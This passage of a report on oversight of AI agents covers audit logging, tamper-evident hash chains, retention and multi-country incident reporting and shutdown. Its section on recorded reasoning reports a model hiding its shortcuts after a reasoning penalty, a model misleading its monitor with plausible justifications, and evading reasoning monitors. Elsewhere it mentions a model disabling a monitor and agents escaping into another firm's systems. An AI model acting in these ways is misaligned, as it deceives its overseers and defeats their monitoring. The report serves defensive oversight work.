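The company can do better by waiting until a task ends and then deciding. By that time it knows whether the gateway refused a call, a person overruled the agent or the amount was unusually large. Suppose rules of this kind select 2% of tasks, including eight of the ten harmful ones, and the company adds a random 1% of the rest:

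| What the company keeps | Storage for six months | Harmful tasks kept in full, out of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 59 TB | 10 |
| A random 1% | 0.6 TB | 0.1 on average |
| Short entries for every task, no text | 3.7 TB | 0, but with an outline of all 10 |
| Short entries for every task, full text for the selected 3% | 5.5 TB | 8 |
| Everything for 30 days, then as in the row above | 14 TB | 10 for 30 days, then at least 8 |

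The last option seems the best value, because rules can only select problems that someone anticipated. A customer who complains on day 20 may reveal a harmful task that no rule selected, and staff can still save the task's full text. The company should also keep the random 1%, which provides a representative sample of ordinary work and a way to discover what the rules miss.

Deciding afterwards requires the collector to hold every trace until its task ends. If tasks take ten minutes, it holds only about 2 gigabytes at a time. An agent that works for a week, or waits for another firm's reply, needs a different rule, such as saving the trace at once and reviewing it later.

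### Making later changes visible

Changing "€60" to "€600" in a record gives it a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two records with the same one. In a hash chain, each entry's hash also covers the hash before it:

h_i = H(h_{i−1} || r_i)

Here r_i is record number i, H is the hash function, and the two bars mean joining the two pieces of data before hashing them. If someone edits record 500, its hash changes, and so does every hash after it. A checker who recomputes the chain will find the first mismatch at record 500.

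Nakrani made 2,000 random edits, deletions, insertions and swaps in chained logs, and the check caught all of them. Checking 100,000 entries took 1.21 seconds. At that speed, the company could check a day's 40 million entries in about eight minutes but would need about a day to check six months of entries.

The end of the chain is a weak point. When Bindschaedler and colleagues altered or deleted entries at ten positions in a log, a plain chain revealed the tampering at nine. It missed the change to the final entry because no later entry could expose it. When a system is stopped, investigators most want to see the final entries.

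A Merkle tree closes this gap once the system has sealed a batch of records, and it makes single records quick to check. The system hashes the records in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on until one hash, the root, is left. Eight records need three levels of pairing. To prove that record 5 belongs to the tree, the retailer supplies the hash of record 6, the combined hash of records 7 and 8, and the combined hash of records 1 to 4. The regulator combines these with the hash of record 5 and checks that the result equals the root.

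An inclusion proof grows by one hash each time the log doubles in size. For 2³⁰ records (roughly a billion), which the company would produce in 27 days, the proof needs 30 hashes of 32 bytes each, or less than a kilobyte. A regulator could therefore check one refund without downloading the log or seeing other customers' cases. With a similar proof, someone who saved last month's root can confirm that this month's log still contains every record in last month's log.

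The retailer could still hide a changed record by recomputing the entire chain or tree. It could also keep two versions of the log and show one to the regulator and the other to the payment company. It must therefore regularly deposit the roots with someone outside its control, which engineers call anchoring. In the *Agent Flight Recorder* tests, only anchoring exposed a second version of the log.

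Bindschaedler and colleagues compare several places to deposit a root. A public blockchain suits firms that haven't agreed on anyone to trust. They estimate that one deposit costs about a fifth of a cent on a low-cost network, so a deposit every minute would cost about $3.30 a day. Firms that already share an auditor can use a timestamping service or a public log for less. For a retailer and one regulator, I expect sending the regulator a root every hour to be enough. An intruder can rewrite anything recorded since the last deposit without being detected, so a shorter interval leaves less time for such changes.

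### What an intact log can't prove

These methods show whether anyone has changed a record since the system sealed it, but not whether the record was true when it was sealed. Seyedkazemi Ardebili acknowledges that someone with the signing key can sign a false record, and that no later check would detect it.

They also don't show that the system recorded everything. A missing batch breaks the sequence of roots, but an action that never reached the recorder leaves no gap. Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude completeness from their design goals. Seyedkazemi Ardebili's recorder captured every expected model call and tool call, but it averaged 0.65 out of 1 for completeness across ten test scenarios because it doesn't capture some other types of event.

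The best check on the log is a record that another firm keeps for its own reasons. If the payment company lists 300,000 refunds for a day and the gateway's log contains 299,997, three refunds either bypassed the gateway or are missing from its log. Software can compare the two records every night. This check works less well for actions that involve no other firm, such as reading customer data, where the retailer has to rely on the database's own access log.

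### Logging before or after the action

The gateway can block each action until it has stored the entry, or it can let the action through and store the entry a moment later. Several 2026 papers measured what recording costs:

| Source | What the figure covers | Added time |
|---|---|---|
| Nakrani | Creating a chained entry | 22 microseconds |
| Kodathala | The gateway's decision | At most 30 microseconds |
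| Bindschaedler and colleagues | A structured entry with chain and tree | 48 microseconds (median) |
| Zhang | The whole process, including permanent storage | 0.7 to 1.3 milliseconds (median) |

Most of the time in Zhang's system goes to storage, and very little to cryptography. Waiting 1.3 milliseconds for each of four tool calls adds about 5 milliseconds to a refund that takes a minute. Even 5,000 calls in a row would add only 6.5 seconds.

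Capacity is a bigger constraint. Zhang's recorder writes entries one at a time and manages about 400 a second. That is plenty for the refund agents, which make 20 tool calls a second, but the company with a million tasks a day averages 463 steps a second, and more at busy times. That company would need several logs running in parallel, each with its own chain. Building the Merkle trees need not slow logging down. *Lightweight Tamper-Evident Log Integrity Verification for IoT Edge Environments* (2026) reports more than 130,000 entries a second for a design that uses them.

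Blocking also makes the agents depend on the log, just as a fail-closed design makes them depend on the stop service, so even a full disk can halt them. Without blocking, the agents keep running when the log fails, but an attacker who disables the log can then act without leaving a record.

The difference matters most during a stop. Suppose the collector sends its entries to storage every five seconds and an operator kills the server just before the next upload. The last 100 tool calls, including 25 refunds, will be missing from the record. Under heavy load, entries can take longer to reach storage. In a test with 314 machines, Seyedkazemi Ardebili's recorder lost nothing, but the slowest 1% of uploads took about 27 seconds or more.

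Blocking the payment until its log entry is stored produces the opposite error. If the gateway stores "about to pay €60" and then crashes, the log records a payment that may never have happened. This is much easier to deal with, because staff have a list of doubtful refunds to check with the payment company. The gateway should therefore write one entry before the payment and another when the reply arrives, so that a first entry without a second marks an in-flight action.

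It is sensible to hold payments and other actions that are hard to reverse until their log entries are written, and to log order lookups afterwards. The gateway can write the entry for a held action to two nearby machines and copy it to the main store later, so that a distant outage doesn't halt refunds. Anchoring can also happen later. In the *Agent Flight Recorder* design, actions continue when the blockchain is unavailable, and the period in which the log could be changed undetected grows until the connection returns. For the hospital's message-sorting system, halting because of a logging fault could be more dangerous than a gap in the log, so it should keep sorting, save entries locally and alert staff.

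### How far to trust recorded reasoning

Treating a model's written reasoning as the explanation for what it did is risky, as an accident at Google shows. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google unintentionally subjected the model's written reasoning to a penalty for taking shortcuts, that is, for earning a good score without doing the task properly.

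Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), found that words associated with shortcuts became 61% rarer during the run, while signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end. In a comparable run without the penalty on the model's reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the change.

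Someone who read only the reasoning would have thought the model was improving. The run was small and didn't contribute to any product, so the effect could be larger or smaller elsewhere. But if the retailer trains its own version of a model, it should avoid penalising the content of the reasoning, because an agent penalised for writing "this exceeds the limit" may learn to exceed the limit without writing it. The retailer can't see how the AI company trained the model, so it should ask whether the company ever penalises the content of the reasoning.

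A model's reasoning can also mislead a monitor. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports a simulation by the UK's AI Security Institute in which OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra looked for violations by GPT-6 Astra. The monitor missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the log of actions, and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning. OpenAI didn't explain the difference, but the monitor may have accepted plausible justifications in the reasoning. OpenAI also didn't publish the number of cases, and the two models are closely related, so other pairs may behave differently.

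There are still good reasons to keep the reasoning text. Exame also describes tests in which reading the reasoning exposed problems that the actions alone did not. In November, OpenAI searched the reasoning of six models for signs that they suspected a test. Depending on the model, it found them in 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one evaluation, but in only 4.6% to 23.5% of the episodes it examined from real use of its coding agent. A log of actions would not have shown these signs. Models may also perform worse when they hide things in their reasoning. According to thezvi, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google's model can often defeat monitoring of its reasoning, but doing so hurts its performance on hard tasks.

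Bindschaedler and colleagues leave reasoning out of their log because its form varies between models, it may contain private data, and suppliers may forbid customers to store it. These are sound reasons to keep it out of the permanent record, but the retailer could hold it separately for a shorter time, label it as complete or summarised, and link it to the action it preceded.

Reviewers should judge the action before they read the agent's reasoning. Even if the agent wrote that the payment was routine, the alarm should stay open until reviewers have confirmed this against the order record, the policy and the payment company's records.

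## Running one system under many jurisdictions

A log that satisfies one country's regulator can break another country's law, and one government's shutdown order can cut off customers in places where the service is legal. Suppose an AI company trains a frontier model and sells two products built on it, an assistant for the public and a credit-scoring service for lenders. It serves the EU, California, New York, Korea and China from shared infrastructure, with one gateway, one log and one stop control.

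Even a product's legal status varies by jurisdiction. The credit-scoring service is high-risk in the EU. According to Eichen's *A Window Into South Korea's AI Basic Act*, Korea's official guidelines generally don't treat a system as "high-impact" if a person with proper authority substantively reviews its output and makes the final decision. A lender in Seoul whose loan officers do this might therefore avoid the high-impact obligations, even though the same software is high-risk in Paris.

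### Deadlines for reporting an incident

Companies have between one hour and 15 days to report a serious incident. The EU deadlines below are for high-risk systems and come from *Article 73* on artificialintelligenceact.eu. The American deadlines are for developers of frontier models and come from the California statute, as published in the legal database Counsel Stack, and the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026). Korea's deadlines come from Eichen. China's come from its general rules on cybersecurity incidents, because its 2023 measures on generative AI require providers to report illegal content but don't specify within how many hours.

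| Where | Deadline | When the clock starts | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | 15 days; 10 after a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | When the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware | Applies, but hardly any system counts as high-risk before December 2027 |
| California | 15 days | When the developer discovers the incident | In force |
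| New York | 72 hours | When the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough for a reasonable belief | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| California and New York, imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | When the developer discovers the risk | As above |
| Korea, most powerful models | 24 hours, then a response report within 7 days and a resolution report within 15 | When the developer becomes aware | Law in force; deadlines only in guidelines |
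| China, serious cybersecurity incidents | 1 hour for operators of critical infrastructure, 4 hours for most others | When the operator discovers or learns of the incident | In force since November 2025 |

If staff discovered an incident at 09:00 on a Monday and it had to be reported in every jurisdiction, the Chinese report would be due by 13:00 that day and the Korean one by Tuesday morning. The EU could require a report by Wednesday, New York by Thursday, and California about two weeks after discovery. Staff in different time zones should record the discovery in one standard time, because 09:00 on Tuesday in Seoul is still Monday evening in New York.

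When a reporting deadline starts matters as much as how long it runs. Suppose a customer sends convincing evidence on Monday that the model has disabled one of its monitors, and the company's engineers confirm it on Thursday afternoon. New York's 72 hours would probably run from Monday, while the company could argue that California's 15 days began on Thursday, after the New York report was due. In the EU, the deadline may run from when a lender notices a problem, even if the lender takes a week to tell the company. Contracts with lenders should therefore require them to report suspected incidents to the company within a day.

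White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that the 2026 amendment postponed only the high-risk rules in Chapter III. Articles 73 and 82 therefore already apply, but they cover few systems.

Korea's deadline is less certain than the table suggests. A draft notice detailing the safety duties set the deadline at seven days after a serious incident, according to Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations*. The notice was still a draft on 24 August 2026, when the Business Software Alliance, an industry group, asked the ministry to delay it until wider changes to the law were finished. The ministry promised not to impose fines for a year after the law took effect in January 2026, and the maximum fine is only 30 million won (about $20,000), so a large company has more to fear from a corrective order.

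Few incidents would be reportable under every law, because the laws cover different harms. If the credit-scoring service began to reject applicants unlawfully because of their ethnicity, it would violate fundamental rights, which the EU counts as a serious incident. California's law targets catastrophic risk, which CalMatters describes as a single event that could kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. But both American laws also cover incidents involving internal use of a model, since their reporting forms must include a question about it.

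The EU has a separate reporting duty for the most powerful general-purpose models. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) report in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI told the Commission's AI Office about its agents' escape into Hugging Face's systems. They conclude that the Act required a report in that case but might not in future ones.

Article 73 also overlaps with existing sector rules on incident reporting. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents* explains that in some of these sectors, Article 73 would cover only violations of fundamental rights, and firms would report everything else under the sector's rules. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) asked the public for examples of such overlaps.

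The company can handle most of this by starting one internal record of the incident at the earliest trigger and drawing every report from it. The EU accepts an incomplete first report, and both states accept amendments. The reports have to agree with one another because authorities share them. EU national authorities must notify the Commission immediately, and New York's office may pass reports to other government bodies.

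Repairs are harder to coordinate than shutdowns. Under Article 73 of the EU AI Act, a provider investigating an incident must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later evaluation of the causes. On shared infrastructure, an urgent fix for Korean customers also changes the system in Europe. The provider should save an exact copy of the faulty version and its settings, notify the EU authority, and then install the fix. It can stop the system before taking these steps, because stopping doesn't alter the system if staff preserve its state.

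### Minimum and maximum retention

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, lets firms keep personal data in identifiable form only as long as its purpose requires, and people can ask them to erase it. The GDPR resolves most of the apparent conflict with the AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs by allowing a firm to refuse erasure where EU or national law requires it to keep the data.

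Suppose a rejected loan applicant asks for erasure three months after the decision. Once the logging rules apply, the lender may keep the log entry until six months after the decision. It still has to delete copies it doesn't need for logging, such as one in a marketing database. After the six months, it needs another reason to keep the entry, such as defending a legal claim.

However, the lender can't rely on the AI Act for this exception until December 2027, when the Act's retention duty begins to apply. If it starts six-month logging before then, it needs a different legal basis. Foreign retention laws don't qualify either, so the lender can't cite China's requirement to keep network logs for at least six months as a reason to refuse a request from a customer in Lyon.

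The longest retention periods mostly apply to documents about a system rather than records of its users. Eichen reports that firms with high-impact AI in Korea must keep their safety documentation for five years. New York will require frontier developers to keep the unredacted versions of published safety documents for the same period, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421* (2026). These documents should contain little personal data. It would be a mistake to keep the whole log for five years because some of its contents must be kept that long.

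### Where data may be stored and read

Some laws also restrict where data can go. China requires operators of critical infrastructure and firms that handle large amounts of personal data to store that data in the country and pass a security assessment before sending it abroad. Any firm also needs official approval to give personal data stored in China to a foreign court or law-enforcement agency. The EU allows transfers of personal data to countries whose data protection the Commission considers adequate, such as Korea, and to other countries under safeguards such as standard contracts.

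Since April 2025, a US Justice Department rule has also barred or restricted access from China to bulk sensitive data about Americans, including financial data on more than 10,000 people. The company's engineers in Shanghai may therefore be unable to read the American credit-scoring logs, while those in San Francisco can't freely download the Chinese ones. A single log that all the company's engineers can read could violate both countries' rules.

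Keeping each market's data separate weakens monitoring, because a fault may be too small to notice in any one place. Suppose an alarm goes off above 12 failures a minute, and a bad update causes four a minute in each of five markets. If each market's staff look only at their own data, no alarm sounds, although the total is 20. The company can solve this by counting failures locally and sending only the totals to a central team. It will still need local staff who can open the underlying records and are on duty when the central team calls.

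### The order to preserve ChatGPT conversations

A court can override a company's deletion schedule with immediate effect. In May 2025 a federal magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve and segregate all output logs that it would otherwise delete. The *New York Times* and other publishers, which were suing OpenAI over copyright, had argued that deleted conversations might contain evidence of ChatGPT reproducing their articles.

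OpenAI normally removed deleted chats within 30 days. The preservation order applied even if a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law required it. It covered ordinary ChatGPT accounts and many software developers, but not Enterprise customers or business customers whose contracts barred OpenAI from storing their data. OpenAI objected, and a district judge upheld the order in June. The general duty to preserve new data ended on 26 September 2025, after about four and a half months, but OpenAI had to keep the data it had already saved under the order.

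The legal position was unclear for European users who asked for erasure during those months. A US court order is not EU or member state law, so the GDPR's exception for legal duties did not obviously apply. The GDPR also allows firms to keep data needed for legal claims, but that exception is easier to defend for a few thousand relevant chats than for every chat Europeans deleted, since most of those had nothing to do with newspapers.

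A company with only one switch for deletion has to keep everything when such an order arrives. If it could suspend deletion by product, region and date, and move the data to a separate store that few employees can open, its lawyers could offer the court a narrower alternative. In November 2025 the same judge ordered OpenAI to give the publishers a sample of 20 million de-identified conversations. A sample that size can show how often a model reproduces articles, though it may miss a particular conversation that one side needs.

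The AI Office's retention orders could have a similar effect. But the amendment published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, restricts the use of data the office collects through these powers to the purposes of the AI Act, while a US court order gives European users no such assurance.

### Erasing data by destroying a key

Tamper-evident logs make erasure awkward, because deleting one customer's entries breaks the chain of hashes that protects everyone else's. Engineers can avoid this by encrypting each customer's personal data with a separate key before writing it to the log. The system computes the hashes over the encrypted text and stores the keys elsewhere. To erase a customer's data, it destroys that customer's key. The log doesn't change, so its hashes still match, but nobody can read that customer's personal data.

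At 32 bytes each, keys for 50 million customers take up only 1.6 gigabytes. Destroying a customer's key also makes that customer's entries unreadable in every backup of the log, so staff don't have to search the backups one by one.

The method has several weaknesses:

- The key store has backups too. If they last 35 days, someone could restore the key for 35 days after the erasure.
- Readable copies may exist outside the log, for example in an email to a supervisor or in data the company used to train a model.
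- Details left unencrypted for searching, such as an order number and a time, may still identify the customer.
- A hash of a short piece of text can reveal it. Anyone can hash every possible date of birth in a few seconds and look for a match, so the hashes of short fields need a secret value mixed in.

Encrypted personal data is still personal data while someone holds the key, but its legal status is less clear once every copy of the key is gone. France's data protection authority accepted in its 2018 advice on blockchains that destroying a key comes close to erasure, but it did not treat the two as identical. Someone may also break today's encryption in future, which matters more for medical records than for retail refunds.

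Key destruction still conflicts with preservation orders, because destroying the key to records that a court has ordered the company to keep destroys evidence. The key service must therefore check for legal holds before it deletes a key. An attacker or dishonest employee could also destroy keys to hide wrongdoing, and the hashes would still match when an inspector checked them. The company should record every key deletion, with the request that justified it, in a separate log, and delay each deletion by a few days so that someone can object.

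### How to stop a service in one country

A government normally has power over activity in its own territory, but the company's gateway has no direct way to tell which requests come from there. It has to use a substitute, and each one fails differently:

| Limit the stop by | How the gateway knows | Who keeps access by mistake | Who loses access by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | The request's internet address | Users whose traffic passes through another country | Visitors, and foreign firms that route traffic through the country |
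| Account | The billing address or registration | Local staff of a multinational that pays from abroad | That multinational's foreign staff, if the paying office is local |
| Contract | A clause on where the customer may use the service | Customers who ignore the clause or apply it late | Everyone under a contract that covers several countries |
| Nationality | Identity papers | People with false or outdated papers | Everyone whose nationality the company hasn't checked |

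Suppose Korea orders a stop and the company uses internet addresses to determine which users are there. The company has 50 million users, 2 million of them in Korea. If 1% of the users in Korea appear to be elsewhere, 20,000 keep access. If 0.1% of the other 48 million appear to be in Korea, 48,000 lose access by mistake. An authority might accept both errors for an ordinary product fault, but it would not accept users in Korea keeping access if a single user could do great harm.

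Addresses are a poor guide to users' locations when the customer is another business. If a retailer's server in Ireland sends requests on behalf of shoppers in Seoul, every request will appear to come from Ireland. As with nationality, the company would depend on the retailer to label each request with the shopper's location.

Agents add another difficulty because one task can involve several countries. A user in Seoul might start an agent that runs in Dublin, reads a file in Paris and orders goods from Shanghai. An order to stop the system in Korea could cover any task started by a user in Korea or any task that affects Korea. The gateway could support both readings if each task carried separate labels for the locations of the user, the data, the server and the action's effect. Sub-agents would have to inherit these labels, since otherwise a blocked task could continue through an unlabeled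 sub-agent.

Contracts work better for large customers, because the company can ask them to separate their users by country before an order arrives. Contracts also protect the company. Anthropic's standard terms, quoted in an article on the legal commentary site Mondaq, let it suspend a service that the law prohibits without owing the customer compensation. According to the same article, export controls can also cause problems that don't depend on nationality. British rules target sending technology abroad, so they could disrupt a British company whose own staff work overseas.

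Rules that depend on users' nationality have the fewest practical solutions. Anthropic ran into this problem in June 2026, when it had 90 minutes to take its models down, according to an Axios report that Perez cites. Collecting every user's nationality in advance would be hard to justify under the GDPR, which lets firms collect only the personal data they need.

An authority may also struggle to reach the company. According to the Mondaq article, it is unclear how EU authorities would use their powers over a high-risk system that runs outside the EU but causes harm inside it. Even when a service runs in a British data centre, a foreign government can order the company to shut it down if the company's headquarters can connect to the data centre.

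### Separate regional copies or one shared system

The company could run a complete copy of its system in each market, or one shared system that applies different rules to different requests. The shared system could use the rules that Kaptein and colleagues propose for judging each step an agent takes. The user's country would be one more input to those rules, so a rule could block an action for a user in Seoul and permit it for one in New York. Developers would not have to rewrite the agent for each market.

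| | Separate regional copies | One shared system |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Each copy needs capacity for its own busiest hour, plus staff | Markets share capacity, but engineers have to maintain and test the rules |
| Spread of failure | Usually one market | Potentially all of them |
| Consistency | Copies drift apart as staff update them at different times | One version of the software, with differences only in the rules |
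| Stopping one market | Shut down its copy | Depends on correct labels |
| Stopping everywhere | Needs a confirmed halt from each copy | One command, if it reaches every server |

Running a separate copy in each market can cost much more than running one shared system. Suppose each of the five markets needs 100 servers at its busiest hour, but those hours fall at different times, so all five together never need more than 300. Separate copies would then require 500 servers, two thirds more than a shared system.

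Running a separate copy of the system in each market doesn't necessarily reduce the total harm from failures. If every system has one serious configuration error a year, five copies serving equal markets have five outages, each affecting a fifth of customers, while a shared system has one outage that affects everyone. The average customer loses service once a year either way. But with separate copies, a single error doesn't force the company to explain itself to every regulator in the same week, and staff can compare the broken copy with four working ones. Google's June 2025 outage showed the danger of sharing when one faulty policy spread around the world within seconds.

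Testing a shared system is manageable if engineers cover only the combinations of rules that can occur. Ten yes-or-no rules produce 1,024 settings, but five markets use only five of them. Cases that involve two jurisdictions at once are harder, such as a Korean user whose data is in Europe. With five places for the user and five for the data, there are 25 combinations, which an automated test can cover before every release.

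Separating a system by region can also make violations harder to detect. Two agents can each follow the rules and break one together, as the bank's two agents could with the takeover files. If one runs in Frankfurt and the other in New York, checks that cover only local steps will miss the combined violation. The first agent's request to the second should carry a label showing that the first has read restricted data, even if the data itself has to stay in Europe.

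A mixture seems best for this company. It can use the same software everywhere and release changes to one market at a time, while keeping personal data, encryption keys and a stop control in each region. China probably needs a separate system, because providers of generative AI for the public there generally have to register with the authorities, and the data restrictions on both sides leave little to share. The company might use a Chinese model there. That would protect Chinese customers from a fault in the company's own model, but its engineers would have to learn a second system.

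### Applying the strictest rule everywhere

A company can avoid many local differences by following the strictest rule everywhere, provided that doing so also satisfies the other rules. A report sent within 24 hours meets a 15-day deadline, and a system with a stop button is lawful where none is required. According to Eichen, Korea's guidelines say that developers should build an emergency stop and that firms using their AI should keep the ability to pause, restart or disable it. A stop control that both the company and the lender can operate should cover these guidelines and the EU's requirement.

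Applying the strictest rules everywhere is simpler to teach and test, and staff handling an incident at night don't have to look up which law applies. But if the company sent every suspected incident to every regulator within four hours, many reports would be false alarms, and officials would have less time for real incidents. The company could instead investigate every incident as if the shortest deadline applied, and send each authority only the reports it requires.

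Retention shows when one rule can't work. Suppose jurisdiction *i* requires a firm to keep a record for at least *mᵢ* months and allows it to keep it for at most *Mᵢ*. A single period can satisfy everyone only if

max(*mᵢ*) ≤ min(*Mᵢ*)

A company can use a single retention period for a record only if the longest minimum that applies does not exceed the shortest maximum. If the minimums are six months and the company's lawyers conclude that the GDPR allows eight, any period from six to eight months works. If another country required 60 months for the same record, no single period would work. The company would have to keep that country's records separately or, if that country accepted it, remove personal details after eight months and keep the rest.

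Two jurisdictions can impose conflicting duties on the same person's data, and keeping separate records for each doesn't resolve the conflict. A court in New York may order the company to preserve a German user's chat that German law requires it to erase, or to hand over a record that Chinese law forbids it to export. Adopting a stricter policy doesn't help either, because obeying one government means disobeying the other. The company can ask the court to narrow the order, seek approval from the other authority, or store less data in the first place, but if all of these fail, its lawyers have to choose which law to break.

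Content rules can conflict in a similar way. A filter strict enough for China's censorship rules would suppress lawful political speech in Europe and America, so a company that applied it everywhere would treat its other users badly, even where the law allowed it. A duty to shut down a system can also conflict with a duty to keep services running. The Mondaq article points out that rules for critical sectors require organisations to withstand foreseeable disruptions, which now include a government shutting down their AI. A hospital might have to stop using a model while continuing to sort patients' messages.

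### Efforts to align the rules

New York's frontier-AI law, the RAISE Act, shows that states can align the wording of their laws and still set different deadlines. Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace its entire text with California's law. In the compromise, lawmakers adopted much of California's wording but kept several of their own provisions, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The two laws now describe reports in almost the same words, but New York's deadline is 72 hours and California's is 15 days. California's may shrink to 48 hours if the legislature follows the governor's panel, which would bring the deadlines closer but not make them equal.

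California and New York would both let a company meet their reporting duty by following a federal standard, if state officials designate one that is at least substantially equivalent to their own. New York would also require copies of the federal reports. No federal law provides such a standard yet. The draft AI Kill Switch Act has a 15-day deadline, which matches California's main deadline, but New York's is three days. A federal law on those terms might therefore replace California's reporting but leave New York's in place, unless Congress also overrode state laws.

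Recognising another country's paperwork is a more modest approach. Korea will accept an impact assessment that a company has already prepared under the EU AI Act or ISO/IEC 42001, and the ministry is working out how. If technical standards led regulators to accept the same log fields and formats, a company could export one record to all of them, even if their deadlines differed. In 2025 the OECD proposed a common format for AI incident reports with 29 criteria, seven of them mandatory.

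Even within the EU, one failure can fall under separate AI, privacy and cybersecurity laws. The Commission has proposed a single entry point where firms could file several kinds of incident report. White & Case noted in its account of the July 2026 changes that the proposed amendments to the privacy and cybersecurity laws were still under negotiation.

On 30 November 2026 British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The G20 is a sensible forum because the EU, the United States, Korea and China all belong to it. But a commitment to disclose incidents would not settle what counts as an incident, who must be told or how soon. Engineers need those details, and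 an agreement among such different governments may have to omit them.

There is also a case for letting some rules differ. Nobody knows whether a 72-hour reporting deadline produces better reports than a 15-day one, and California and New York could find out by comparing the reports they receive. Governments also disagree about values, so a common rule on content would probably be either empty or oppressive. If a single worldwide standard contained an error, every company could end up copying it. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, by the law firm Wiley, notes that the state's separate standard is in tension with the Trump administration's preference for one federal law. A weak federal law that replaced the states' rules would reduce the number of rules without making anyone safer.

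Differences between jurisdictions' rules burden small companies more than large ones. A large AI company can pay lawyers in five jurisdictions, while a small lender may leave a market. That is a good reason to align definitions, report formats and when deadlines start to run, which have little to do with national values. Shutdown orders are different because, if countries enforced one another's automatically, a justified order would take effect faster, but a mistaken or politically motivated one would also spread to every market. Governments could agree to alert one another immediately and share the evidence, but still decide separately whether to stop the system.
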